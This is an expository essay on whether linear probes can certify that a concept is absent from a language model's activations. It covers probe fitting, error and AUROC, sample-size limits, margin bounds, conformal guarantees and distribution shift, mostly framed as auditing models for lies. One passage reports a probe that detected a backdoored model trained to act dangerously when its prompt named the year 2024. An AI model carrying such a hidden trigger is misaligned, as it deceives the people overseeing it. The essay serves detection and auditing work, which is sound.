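# Whether linear probes can certify that a concept is absent from a model's activations

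## What a linear probe is and what certifying absence would mean

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces a new list, called its activation for that input. In a language model, the input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces one activation per token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher fits to these activations, without changing the network, to find out whether they contain information about a concept, such as whether a sentence is in French or a statement is false.

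Most probing research looks for positive results. An auditor who wants to rule out a concept needs a negative one, but a probe can fail to detect a concept either because the model lacks it or because the probe was the wrong instrument for it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying network internals, lists inappropriate uses of probing, including concluding from low accuracy that a model does not encode a property.

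The name "probe" comes from work on image recognition. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of a trained network and compared the classifiers to thermometers measuring temperature in many places at once. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, applied the idea to concepts that were not among the network's own categories. For "striped", they would train a linear classifier to distinguish the activations for photographs of striped things from those for random photographs. They called the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary a concept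 activation vector.

### Fitting a probe and counting its errors

Suppose an auditor asks whether a language model represents that a statement is false. The model's activations have 4,096 entries, a common width for models of seven or eight billion parameters. The auditor collects short statements, some true ("Lisbon is in Portugal") and some false ("Lisbon is in Norway"), labels each one, runs them through the model and stores the activation x at one chosen layer, at the statement's last token. Every statement is now a labelled point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The probe computes a weighted sum of the entries,

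score = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆x₄₀₉₆ + b,

and classifies the statement as false if the score exceeds a threshold t. Geometrically, the boundary is a flat surface perpendicular to w. Everything depends on the choice of w, and there are four usual ways to make it. Below, yᵢ is +1 for a false statement and −1 for a true one, μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean activations of the false and the true statements, and Σ is the covariance matrix that both classes share.

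- **Logistic regression** minimises the sum over all examples of log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))). It is the two-class case of the classifier that Alain and Bengio used. The problem is convex, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.
- **The maximum-margin classifier** minimises ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every example, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest point. It exists only if the two classes are linearly separable; a softer version tolerates violations at a price.
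- **Linear discriminant analysis (LDA)** sets w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), which gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot anyway.
- **The difference of class means** sets w = μ₁ − μ₀ and ignores the covariance.

Even the crudest of the four, a difference of means, can work well. Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for a model trained to behave dangerously when its prompt gave the year as 2024 and normally when it gave 2023. The detector's direction was the difference between the mean activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the assistant was doing something dangerous. It separated triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUROC above 99%, though its training data included no examples of the trigger.

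In the auditor's case, a "positive" is a false statement. A false negative, or miss, is a false statement that scores below the threshold t, and a false positive is a true statement that scores above it. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases misses, so a miss rate means little without a stated threshold. One convention is to report recall at a fixed false-positive rate. The auditor sets t so that, say, 1% of true statements score above it, then reports the share of false statements that also do. The miss rate is one minus that share. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen false statement scores above a randomly chosen true one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect ranking, and 0.5 is chance.

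AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it doesn't determine a probe's miss rate at any particular threshold. Two probes, A and B, can both have an AUROC of 0.95 but miss very different shares of the false statements. Probe A scores 95% of the false statements above every true statement and the other 5% below all of them. Probe B scores every false statement above the same 95% of true statements and below the remaining 5%. At a threshold that allows 1% false positives, probe A misses 5% of the false statements and probe B misses all of them. Similarly, a probe with an AUROC of 0.99 can miss every false statement at any false-positive rate below 1%. An auditor who wants to rule something out should therefore treat AUROC as a measure of ranking and ask for recall separately.

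### A low score and a failed fit

"The probe found nothing" can describe two different results. In the first, an auditor applies a working probe to a new statement and gets a low score. The auditor might then conclude that the concept is absent from this input. In the second, the auditor cannot find a working probe. Whatever w the fitting procedure returns, true and false statements score alike on fresh data. The auditor might then conclude that this layer, or this model, does not encode the concept.

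The claim about an input requires a good probe, and it is stronger the lower the probe's miss rate. If the probe ranks inputs no better than chance, its low score for "Lisbon is in Norway" is not evidence of absence. The claim about a layer rests instead on probes failing, and it also covers classifiers the auditor never fitted. To extend that claim to the whole model, the auditor must test the other layers and token positions too. Token position alone can decide the result, because in a typical language model an activation depends only on the text up to and including its own token. The activation at "is" in "Lisbon is in Norway" cannot encode the statement's falsehood, because "Norway" has not yet appeared.

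A network can encode a concept even when the concept is absent from its input. *What is Missing?* (2026) shows this with a small experiment in which a network learned to sort images by whether they contained a green pixel. After training, one of its two output units encoded the absence of green, so the network still encodes the concept when it processes an image without a green pixel, because it computes that green is absent.

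The auditor's labels can also differ from what the model represents, because the labels are based on facts about the world. If the training data had placed Lisbon in Norway, a probe that perfectly tracked what the model represents as true would still be scored as wrong on the statement "Lisbon is in Norway."

### Independence, linear decoding and use

Suppose the auditor is after the claim about the layer. It comes in three strengths.

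Statistical independence is the strongest form of absence. It means that activations have the same distribution for true statements as for false ones, so no classifier, whatever its form or size, could do better than guessing. The absence of linear decoding is weaker. It means that no weighted sum of the 4,096 entries predicts the label better than a constant guess, under any convex measure of error. Researchers call this linear guardedness, and it holds exactly when the two class means are equal. A concept can satisfy it and still be fully recoverable from the activations. For example, two entries of the activation might each be +1 or −1 with equal chance, with the concept being whether they agree. Both class means are then zero and every weighted sum has an AUROC of 0.5, but multiplying the two entries recovers the concept without error.

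Later layers of a network can perform that kind of operation, so the model may be able to use information that a linear probe fails to find. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compares a small probe to a child on a scavenger hunt. An adult can surely follow any clues the child can, but the child's failure doesn't show that an adult would fail too.

The third kind of absence concerns use. It means that the model's output does not depend on the concept at this layer, whether or not a probe can decode it. A concept can be easy to decode but unused, because activations can contain leftovers from earlier computation that nothing downstream uses. A concept can also affect the model's output in a form that no linear probe detects, so a failure of linear decoding does not rule out use. Independence between the activations and the concept would rule out use on the population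 in question, because later layers cannot respond to a difference that the activations do not contain.

Kim and colleagues devised an early test of whether a network uses a concept. They moved an activation a tiny step along the concept's direction and calculated whether the network's score for a class, say "zebra", went up or down. They then reported the share of zebra images for which it went up. Since even random photographs yield a direction, they repeated the fit, typically 500 times with fresh random examples, and accepted a concept only if the average share differed significantly from one half. The test was designed to detect use, and a share near one half is weak evidence that the network doesn't use the concept, because the concept could raise the zebra score in half of the images and lower it in the other half. Removing a concept is a cruder test with a related weakness. Barez and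 colleagues point out that unchanged behaviour after the removal does not establish that the model ignored the concept, because a redundant copy or another pathway may have produced the same behaviour.

Yetman's philosophical account of representation gives four conditions that are jointly sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. Yetman stays neutral on whether these conditions are necessary, so showing that one of them fails does not prove that the representation is missing. Many probing studies have worked with a simpler assumption. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) states its strong form, that a model represents a property if and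 only if a probe can consistently predict it. An auditor who certifies absence needs the "only if", which is harder to defend than the "if".

### Why independence is rarely available

A function is injective if it never sends two different inputs to the same output. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that standard decoder-only language models almost surely have this property, meaning that different prompts produce different activations at the last token.

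The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' activations as a function of the model's parameters. Each component of the network is real-analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it around every point, so the squared distance is too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a draw from a continuous distribution has probability zero of hitting. One can always construct parameters that give the two prompts different activations, so the function is not zero everywhere. Random initialisation therefore gives the prompts different activations with probability one. Training preserves this because a gradient descent step with step size between 0 and 1 cannot map a set of parameters with positive volume onto a set with zero volume.

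Nikolaou and colleagues searched for counterexamples to this result by comparing 100,000 prompts pair by pair, about five billion comparisons, and found no collision in any model or layer. The threshold for a collision was a distance of one millionth. In Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last.

If the activation identifies the text, it also determines everything that the text determines. For example, the sentence "Lisbon is in Norway" is false given the facts of geography, so there is a function from the activation to the label "false". It recovers the sentence and checks it against those facts. The activation can be independent of the concept only if the text itself carries no information about the concept, and an auditor who found this would have learned only about the data, not the model. Nikolaou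 and colleagues make the same point about probing, concluding that a probe's failure is not due to missing information.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, had reached a related conclusion about BERT, a language model from 2018. They measured content by mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Processing a sentence can't add information about a label, so BERT's activations hold no more information about grammar than the sentence does. They also assumed that no two tokens in context share an activation. Under that assumption, a token and its context can in principle be recovered from the activation, so the activations hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence, a result that doesn't depend on fitting a probe.

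Their analysis also shows why a failed probe is such weak evidence of missing information. Write H(T) for the uncertainty about the label T and H_q(T | R) for the average error, in the same units, of a probe q that predicts T from the activation R. Then

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R).

A probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the activations and the concept. If it does no better than guessing, that bound is zero, which tells us nothing because mutual information is never negative. Showing that the information is absent would require an upper bound, which failed probes can't provide, however many are trained. Pimentel and colleagues' results illustrate the problem. On their assumption, BERT's activations must carry at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText, a fixed list of word vectors that ignores context. They trained 50 neural-network probes per setting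 and kept the best, but in six of eleven languages the estimate for BERT was lower than the one for fastText. In Turkish, the remaining uncertainty was 0.36 for BERT and 0.23 for fastText. If their assumption holds, even well-tuned nonlinear probes failed to extract information that was present.

Some technical reservations bear on how much this should trouble an auditor. The theorem concerns real numbers, while actual models compute with finite precision, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes. Nikolaou and colleagues tested several models with coarsely rounded weights and again found no collisions. A prompt can also be recoverable in principle but hard to compute. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm rebuilds a prompt token by token, trying candidates until one reproduces the stored activation. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 short prompts exactly,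 taking 28 seconds each on average. But it needs the activations at all positions in a layer, and the auditor stored only the last one. They leave an efficient method for that case to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise describes the problem as having a single correct answer that is hard to compute.

More seriously, the theorem also applies to a randomly initialised network that has learned nothing. Such a network "contains" the falsity of "Lisbon is in Norway" as much as a trained one does, because the geographical knowledge needed to judge the sentence comes from outside the network. An auditor who wants to learn about the model therefore cannot be looking for information in this sense. Alain and Bengio found that passing images of handwritten digits through the random layers of an untrained network cut a linear probe's test error from 8% to 2%. Those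 layers could not add information about the digit, but they made the existing information easier for a linear classifier to use. Pimentel and colleagues call this property ease of extraction and leave its definition to others.

This also counts against Yetman's more hopeful remark that if every probe one tries fails, there is strong though defeasible evidence that the information is not present. Yetman defines information as mutual information, and under that definition injectivity makes the conclusion false for any concept the text determines. The remark is easier to accept as a claim about accessible information, but then one has to specify what the information is accessible to. *Conditional probing* (2021) does this in its definitions by naming a probe family, a fixed set of functions from activations to predictions, before it measures anything. "No linear decoding" is then a modest claim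 about one particular family, which evidence can support or undermine.

### The certificate

A certificate of absence is a claim that a concept is absent, with a stated population, error bound, confidence level and list of assumptions. The auditor must also specify whether the concept is absent from an input or from a layer. For a layer, the auditor must specify whether absence means that the activations are independent of the concept, that the concept can't be linearly decoded from them, or that the model doesn't use it.

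The population is the set of inputs that the claim covers, and a certificate doesn't apply outside it. Yetman reports that Levinstein and Herrmann's probes for truth worked on ordinary statements but did badly on negated versions of them, with some probes scoring below chance. The confidence level accounts for chance variation in the sample. The assumptions typically include that the labels are right and that future inputs resemble the tested ones.

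For a single input, the auditor might certify, with 95% confidence, that at most 2% of false one-sentence statements about geography score below t. How far to trust a low score also depends on the base rate of false statements. If the probe misses 2% of false statements and has a false-positive rate of 1%, about 2% of the low-scoring statements are false when half of all statements are, and about 15% when nine in ten are. For the layer, the auditor might certify, with 95% confidence, that no linear classifier on these activations has an AUROC above 0.55 on the same population. That bound must hold for every direction in the 4,096-dimensional space, including those the auditor never tried.

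## Error guarantees for linear discriminants and maximum-margin boundaries

An auditor needs a bound on the probe's miss rate to certify that a concept is absent from a single input. Statistical theory provides several such bounds for linear classifiers. Some require assumptions about the shape of the data, while others require only a count of errors on fresh examples.

### The error of a linear discriminant

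Suppose that half of all statements are false, and that activations are Gaussian with mean μ₁ for false statements, mean μ₀ for true ones, and the same covariance matrix Σ for both. The auditor scores each activation x as wᵀx, where w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) is the LDA direction. A weighted sum of jointly Gaussian entries is Gaussian, so the scores in each class are Gaussian, and the error depends only on the distance between the two classes' mean scores and on the standard deviation they share.

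The distance between the curves is w·(μ₁ − μ₀) = (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). Statisticians write this as Δ² and call Δ the Mahalanobis distance between the means. It is a distance in units of standard deviations, with an allowance for correlations. The variance of the score within a class is wᵀΣw, which also works out to Δ². The curves are therefore Δ² apart and each has a standard deviation of Δ, so a threshold halfway between them lies Δ/2 standard deviations from either mean:

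error = Φ(−Δ/2),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. The error is 31% at Δ = 1, 16% at Δ = 2 and 2.3% at Δ = 4.

The same two curves determine the AUROC, which is Φ(Δ/√2), and the miss rate at a 1% false-positive rate, which is Φ(2.33 − Δ). At Δ = 1, the AUROC is 0.76 and the probe misses 91% of false statements at that false-positive rate. To miss at most 2% of them, an auditor needs a Δ of about 4.4, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.999.

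*On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis* (Wang and Jiang, 2017) notes that no classifier does better under these assumptions. If they hold, an auditor can use a small Δ to rule out accurate nonlinear probes as well as linear ones. They fail in the earlier example of two ±1 entries whose agreement is the concept. The classes there share a mean but not a covariance matrix, so the formula gives an error of 50% where a nonlinear probe makes none. Φ(−Δ/2) is an error rate for two Gaussian populations that differ only in their means, but a layer can encode a concept through any other difference between the classes.

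Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, do a similar calculation for the vectors that Kim and colleagues introduced, without requiring equal covariances. They treat the probe's direction as random because it depends on which examples the researcher collected. For a difference of class means, the direction has mean μ₁ − μ₀ and covariance Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₀/n₀, where μ, Σ and n are each class's mean, covariance and number of examples. From these they compute the mean and variance of the scores in each class. The predicted error is the overlap of the two bell curves with those means and variances.

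Schnoor and colleagues assume that activations are concentrated. This means that for any function of the activation that never changes faster than the activation itself, the probability of a value more than t from the function's average is at most C·exp(−(t/σ)^q), with constants that don't grow with the dimension. Independent Gaussian entries of equal variance satisfy this, as does the output of a neural network layer applied to them. The error formula also assumes that scores within each class are Gaussian, which they consider highly realistic for concentrated data. They tested the prediction on ResNet-18, an image classifier, with the concept "blue" against random noise. At several layers, the predicted curves closely matched the histograms of test scores.

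A bell curve that fits the middle of a histogram of probe scores is weaker evidence about the tails, where a threshold with 1% false positives falls. If a probe responds to a feature that most lies have but some lack, the lies' scores form two humps, and a single bell curve can badly underestimate how many lies the probe misses.

Schnoor and colleagues also discuss the negative class, which is often overlooked. To fit a vector for "blue", a researcher needs examples of "not blue", which might be other photographs or pure noise. This choice is rather arbitrary, and the vector can depend strongly on it. They demonstrate the vulnerability with an attack that manipulates the vector, and with it the concept's apparent influence on the network's predictions. For an auditor, this means that Δ is a distance between two chosen populations and not a property of the concept alone. Lies, for example,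 may be far from random web text because of their topic and style, but close to honest answers to the same questions.

### The cost of estimating the direction

So far the means have been known exactly. A real auditor estimates them from n labelled statements, and in 4,096 dimensions that is expensive. Consider the easiest case, in which Σ is the identity matrix, the classes are equal in size and the probe is the difference of the two sample means. Each entry of the estimated difference carries an error with variance 4/n, so over d entries the squared length of the noise is about 4d/n. Random noise is nearly perpendicular to the true difference, which leaves the distance between the two score curves at about Δ². But it widens both curves, to a standard deviation of √(Δ² + 4d/n). Hence

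accuracy ≈ Φ( Δ² / (2√(Δ² + 4d/n)) ).

This is a special case of a theorem by Wang and Jiang, who let the dimension and the sample size grow in proportion. With d = 4,096, n = 1,000 and Δ = 1, the squared length of the noise is 16.4, compared with 1 for the signal, and the fitted direction is about 76° away from the true one. The fitted probe is therefore about 55% accurate, although the feature supports 69% accuracy.

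On a test set of 100 statements, guessing produces accuracies with a standard deviation of five percentage points, so the auditor can't tell 55% from chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, the auditor would need roughly 700 test statements. More training data helps too, but slowly when the feature is faint:

| Δ | Best possible accuracy | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
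|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 55% | 62% | 68% |
| 2 | 84% | 67% | 80% | 84% |
| 4 | 98% | 92% | 97% | 98% |

Unequal class sizes make the probe less reliable, and audits often have them because confirmed lies are scarce. Suppose the auditor has 100 lies and 900 honest statements, and that Δ = 4, so the best probe would err on 2.3% of each. The estimated mean of the lies contains a lot of noise specific to those 100 examples, which new lies don't share, so most new lies land on the honest side of the midpoint between the two estimated means. By Wang and Jiang's formula, the probe misses about 90% of new lies, though its AUROC is still about 0.93. Wang and Jiang derive a threshold correction that brings the error in both classes to about 15%. An auditor could also reset the threshold on fresh data.

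Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and this can help or hurt. For a difference of means with balanced classes, Wang and Jiang replace 4d/n by (4/n)·tr(Σ²), where tr(Σ²) is the sum of the squared variances along the principal directions. Write δ for μ₁ − μ₀. The accuracy is then about

Φ( δ·δ / (2√(δᵀΣδ + (4/n)·tr(Σ²))) ).

Suppose that 100 directions have variance 1 and the other 3,996 hardly vary. If the classes differ by one standard deviation along one of the 100, a difference-of-means probe trained on 1,000 statements gets 66% accuracy, close to the optimum of 69%. If they instead differ by one standard deviation along a low-variance direction, whose standard deviation is 0.1, Δ is still 1 and the optimum is still 69%. But the probe gets only 50.3%, because the noise from the 100 high-variance directions is much larger than the difference between the classes.

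LDA gives high-variance directions less weight, but it must estimate Σ to do so. Wang and Jiang show that, with balanced classes, estimating Σ multiplies the quantity inside Φ by a further √(1 − d/n). For Δ = 1, identity covariance and 5,000 statements, LDA reaches 54% accuracy, compared with 60% for a difference of means. With only 1,000 statements, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse, so standard LDA cannot be computed.

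Bickel and Levina proved in 2004 that the error of LDA tends to one half as the ratio of dimensions to examples grows without limit, a result that *Supervised Classification Using Sparse Fisher's LDA* (2013) restates. *Fast rate of convergence in high dimensional linear discriminant analysis* (2009) strengthens this result by showing that LDA cannot be relied on to approach the best possible error unless that ratio tends to zero. The usual remedy is to add a constant to the diagonal of the estimated covariance matrix before inverting it, a method that *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (2015) analyses. As the constant grows, the discriminant approaches a plain difference of means, which ignores correlations. Ignoring correlations can increase the error. In an example from *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space* (2010), a classifier that ignores them errs on 30.9% of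 cases, while one that uses them errs on 6.7%.

Fitting can fail even when the classes are perfectly distinguishable. *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* shows that noise accumulating in the estimated means can leave almost all linear discriminants no better than guessing. But if only a few entries of Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) are nonzero, a method that searches for sparse directions can come close to the optimum, even when the dimension grows exponentially with the sample size. So near-chance accuracy from one fitting method on 1,000 statements mostly reflects the limits of that method at that sample size.

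### Separable training data and wide margins

A maximum-margin classifier needs training data that some flat boundary divides without error. This condition is easy to meet in 4,096 dimensions. Cover's theorem of 1965 gives the number of ways to assign p points in N dimensions to two classes so that a flat boundary through the origin can separate them. It assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent.

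Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the result by adding one point at a time. Let C(p, N) be the number of separable labellings. If some separating boundary for the old points passes through the new point, a tiny shift puts that point on either side, so the old labelling gives rise to two new ones. Otherwise it gives rise to one. Forcing a boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so C(p, N − 1) labellings are of the kind that doubles. Therefore

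C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1),

and repeated substitution gives C(p, N) = 2·Σ C(p − 1, i), where the sum runs over i from 0 to N − 1 and the C(p − 1, i) inside it are ordinary binomial coefficients. When p is at most N, the total is 2ᵖ, which is every possible labelling.

A bias term b lets a probe's boundary lie away from the origin, which adds one dimension. The probe can therefore separate any labelling of up to d + 1 points in general position, which is 4,097 statements for the auditor. With 1,000 statements, a linear probe could perfectly separate "true" from "false", statements collected on a Monday from those collected on a Tuesday, or statements assigned heads from those assigned tails by coin flips. Zero training error at this sample size is therefore not evidence that the activations encode the concept. By Orhan's approximation, the share of labellings that are separable falls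 sharply, from about 98% at 8,000 points to about 1% at 8,400.

Since almost any labelling of a small sample is separable, theorists look at how wide the gap is. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) measures the capacity of a family of classifiers by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For data inside a ball of radius R, linear classifiers with a margin of at least ρ have a VC dimension of at most min{d, 4R²/ρ²} + 1. If the margin is wide enough, the number of dimensions drops out. A typical error bound built on this idea holds with probability 1 − η over the draw of the training sample:

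error ≤ ν + √( (c/n)·( (R²/ρ²)·log²n + log(1/η) ) ),

where ν is the share of training points that are misclassified or lie within ρ of the boundary, and c is a constant. Later work sharpened the formula. *Near-Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Support Vector Machines* (2020) came close to matching upper and lower bounds. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, proved the first bound that is asymptotically tight in the trade-off between the margin, the share of training points that attain it, the failure probability and the sample size.

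For the coin-flip labels on 1,000 points of pure Gaussian noise in 4,096 dimensions, a separating boundary exists with a margin of at least about 1.8 standard deviations. But the points lie about 64 standard deviations from the origin, so 4R²/ρ² is about 5,300. This is larger than d, which is 4,096, so the margin does not improve the bound.

A different guarantee counts support vectors, the training points that lie exactly on the margin. If the auditor deletes any other training point and refits, the boundary stays where it was, and the deleted point still falls on the correct side. So in leave-one-out testing, where the auditor deletes each point in turn, refits and classifies the deleted point, the number of errors can't exceed the number of support vectors. *Hyperplane bounds for neural feature mappings* (2022) credits this observation to Vapnik and Chapelle. Averaged over training sets,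 the leave-one-out error rate equals the expected error of a probe fitted to n − 1 examples, which gives

expected error after n − 1 examples ≤ (expected number of support vectors after n examples) / n.

*Model Selection for Support Vector Machine Classification* cautions that the average gives no information about the variance, so an individual probe may do much worse. *A Quadratic Loss Multi-Class SVM* (2008) gives a geometric bound: a maximum-margin classifier makes at most D²/γ² leave-one-out errors, where γ is the margin and D is the diameter of the smallest sphere around the support vectors. If the margin is an eighth of the diameter, the classifier makes at most 64 such errors in any number of dimensions, or 0.64% of 10,000 statements.

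These results assume that training and test points come from the same population. *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization* (2026) derives inequalities that need no such assumption. One compares a maximum-margin classifier fitted to part of a data set with another fitted to the whole. The first classifier's average squared loss on the remaining points is at most the increase in ‖w‖² from the first fit to the second, multiplied by a constant that depends on those points' activations. Since the margin is 1/‖w‖, the loss is small if adding the points hardly narrows the margin. The inequality is deterministic, but the auditor needs labels for the remaining points to evaluate it, so it can't guarantee that the classifier is right about an unlabelled input.

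Margin and support-vector bounds are upper bounds on a probe's error, so they can't show that the error is high. A wide margin guarantees a low error on new draws from the population. A narrow margin makes the bound useless, but it gives no reason to think that the layer lacks the concept. The bounds also cover only the overall error. If one statement in a hundred is false, a probe that never flags a statement as false has an error of 1%, even though it misses every false statement. A wide margin also may not come from the concept, because a maximum-margin probe can use correlated features, as Kumar, Tan and Sharma showed in 2022.

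### Dropping the Gaussian assumption

An auditor who doubts the bell curves can keep the means and covariances and drop everything else. Let the threshold lie κ standard deviations below the mean score of the false statements. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality then gives

miss rate ≤ 1 / (1 + κ²)

for every distribution with that mean and variance. At three standard deviations it allows 10% misses, against 0.13% for a Gaussian.

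In the worst case, a tenth of the false statements score exactly three standard deviations below the mean, and the rest score a third of a standard deviation above it. The mean is zero and the variance is one, as required, and a tenth of the statements sit right at the threshold. An auditor might well encounter a similar distribution if the model handled one kind of falsehood differently from the others.

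Lanckriet, Bhattacharyya and colleagues used this inequality to build a classifier in *Minimax Probability Machine* and developed it further in *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification* (2002). The classifier chooses the boundary with the highest guaranteed accuracy over all distributions with the given class means and covariances. Assuming Gaussian classes would give the same boundary, but the guaranteed accuracy would be Φ(κ) instead of κ²/(1 + κ²).

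They tested the linear version on five benchmark data sets, averaging over 50 random splits into training and test data. The table compares their worst-case guarantee and test accuracy with the accuracy implied by a Gaussian assumption for the same κ, calculated from their figures.

| Data set | Worst-case guarantee | Gaussian promise | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twonorm | 80.2% | 97.8% | 96.0% |
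| Breast cancer | 84.4% | 99.0% | 97.2% |
| Ionosphere | 63.3% | 90.5% | 85.4% |
| Pima diabetes | 31.2% | 75.0% | 73.8% |
| Sonar | 62.4% | 90.1% | 75.1% |

The worst-case accuracy guarantee held every time, though for the diabetes data it was below chance. The accuracy guaranteed under the Gaussian assumption was too high every time, by one to fifteen points. Part of that gap may come from estimation error, since Lanckriet and colleagues used sample means and covariances in place of the true values and left the statistical consequences open.

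An error guarantee that holds for any distribution of scores requires the classes to be far apart. To guarantee at most 2% misses and 1% false positives, the threshold must lie 7 standard deviations from the mean of the false statements and about 10 from the mean of the true ones. If both classes are Gaussian, the means need to be only 4.4 standard deviations apart. The inequality constrains the scores of one probe on one population, so it doesn't apply to information that the probe's weighted sum leaves out.

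### Guarantees from held-out data

The auditor can avoid nearly all of these assumptions by testing the finished probe on labelled statements that played no part in fitting it. Suppose the true miss rate at threshold t is p. The probability of catching all of n independently drawn positives is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Zero misses in n positives therefore bounds the miss rate near 3/n at 95% confidence. The certificate for geography statements, with at most 2% misses, requires 149 false statements that all score above t. One miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two misses to about 6.3/n.

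The 3/n bound does not depend on the dimension or shape of the distribution. It holds even for a probe that tracks the wrong feature, provided that feature accompanies falsehood throughout the population. The auditor must fix the probe and the threshold before looking at the test positives. Someone who tries 50 probes on them and keeps one that missed nothing must use about 6.9/n instead. The positives must also be independent draws, and 150 rewordings of ten sentences are closer to ten draws than to 150. With ten positives and no misses, the exact bound on the miss rate is 26%. Showing that the probe misses at most one lie in 10,000 requires testing about 30,000 lies with no misses. Because a probe that flags everything never misses, the auditor must also report false positives.

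Conformal risk control turns the procedure around. The auditor names a tolerable miss rate α and lets the data choose the threshold. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start from a loss that can only fall as the rule becomes more cautious. Misses are such a loss, because lowering t never creates one. Given n positives set aside for calibration, the auditor picks the least cautious threshold that satisfies

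(number of calibration misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With n = 149 and α = 2%, this allows two misses among the calibration positives. The guarantee assumes only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. A new false statement is then equally likely to take any rank among the 150 scores, and the probe misses it only if it ranks among the lowest three, which has a probability of 3/150, or 2%.

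Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on a model that outlines polyps in medical images. With 1,000 calibration images and a target of 10% missed pixels, the model missed an average of 9.87% over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. They also show that the method is not too conservative, because the expected loss is at least α − 2/(n + 1) for well-behaved losses between 0 and 1.

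*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the expectation is over both the calibration data and the test point. The guarantee therefore applies to the average across audits, whereas the 3/n rule gives a confidence level for a particular probe and threshold. For example, if the threshold is set using 149 calibration positives and no scores tie, the true miss rate exceeds 2% in about 43% of audits and 4% in about 6% of them. *ReCIRC* (2026) also requires the data used to fit the model to be independent of the calibration and test points, so the auditor can't reuse the probe's training statements for calibration.

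Error guarantees from held-out data can support the claim that a concept is absent from a particular input. If a probe misses 2% of false statements, a low score is evidence that a new statement from the same population isn't false. These guarantees don't establish that the concept is absent from a layer's activations. A probe that misses 40% of false statements may not use information that another classifier could detect at the same layer, and testing the first probe on more statements wouldn't reveal it.

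### What distribution shift does to the guarantees

All the probabilistic guarantees above require new inputs to come from the population that the auditor sampled. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) notes that real applications may violate this requirement. Audits normally do, because the auditor calibrates on lies that people wrote or prompted for but needs to detect lies that the model might tell without being prompted to.

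A crude correction uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two populations assign to any one event. If the positives used to test the probe and the new positives are 0.1 apart, the miss rate can rise by at most ten percentage points. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a more general bound that doesn't require independent data and adds up the distances between the new case and each calibration case. With 149 calibration cases at a distance of 0.001 each, the guarantee weakens from 2% to about 17%.

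An auditor can do better if the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and label does not, by weighting each calibration case by how much more common its kind is in the new population than in calibration. The auditor can estimate these weights from unlabelled data. If the new input is of a kind that was very rare in calibration, its own weight dominates and the method falls back on its most cautious setting, which for a probe means flagging the input. No finite weight exists for a kind that never occurred in calibration.

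Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give a bound that takes the family of classifiers into account. Let S be the population the auditor sampled and T the one that matters. For any linear probe h,

error on T ≤ error on S + D + λ.

D is the largest difference, over all pairs of linear probes, between how often the two probes disagree on S and how often they disagree on T. The last term, λ, is the smallest total error on S and T that any single linear probe achieves. The auditor can get the error on S from the LDA formula, a margin bound or a held-out test, and D and λ are the same in each case. If the auditor has established an error of 2% on S, D is 0.10 and λ is 0.05, the error on T is guaranteed to be at most 17%.

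Estimating D requires only unlabelled activations, but an upper bound on D has to cover all pairs of linear probes, so the auditor must again rule out classifiers nobody has tried. Cover's theorem also implies that some flat boundary perfectly separates the samples from S and T if they contain at most 4,097 activations in total, in general position. The estimate of D then takes its maximum value of 1, and the error bound exceeds 100%. The auditor needs several times as many activations as dimensions for the estimate to be informative.

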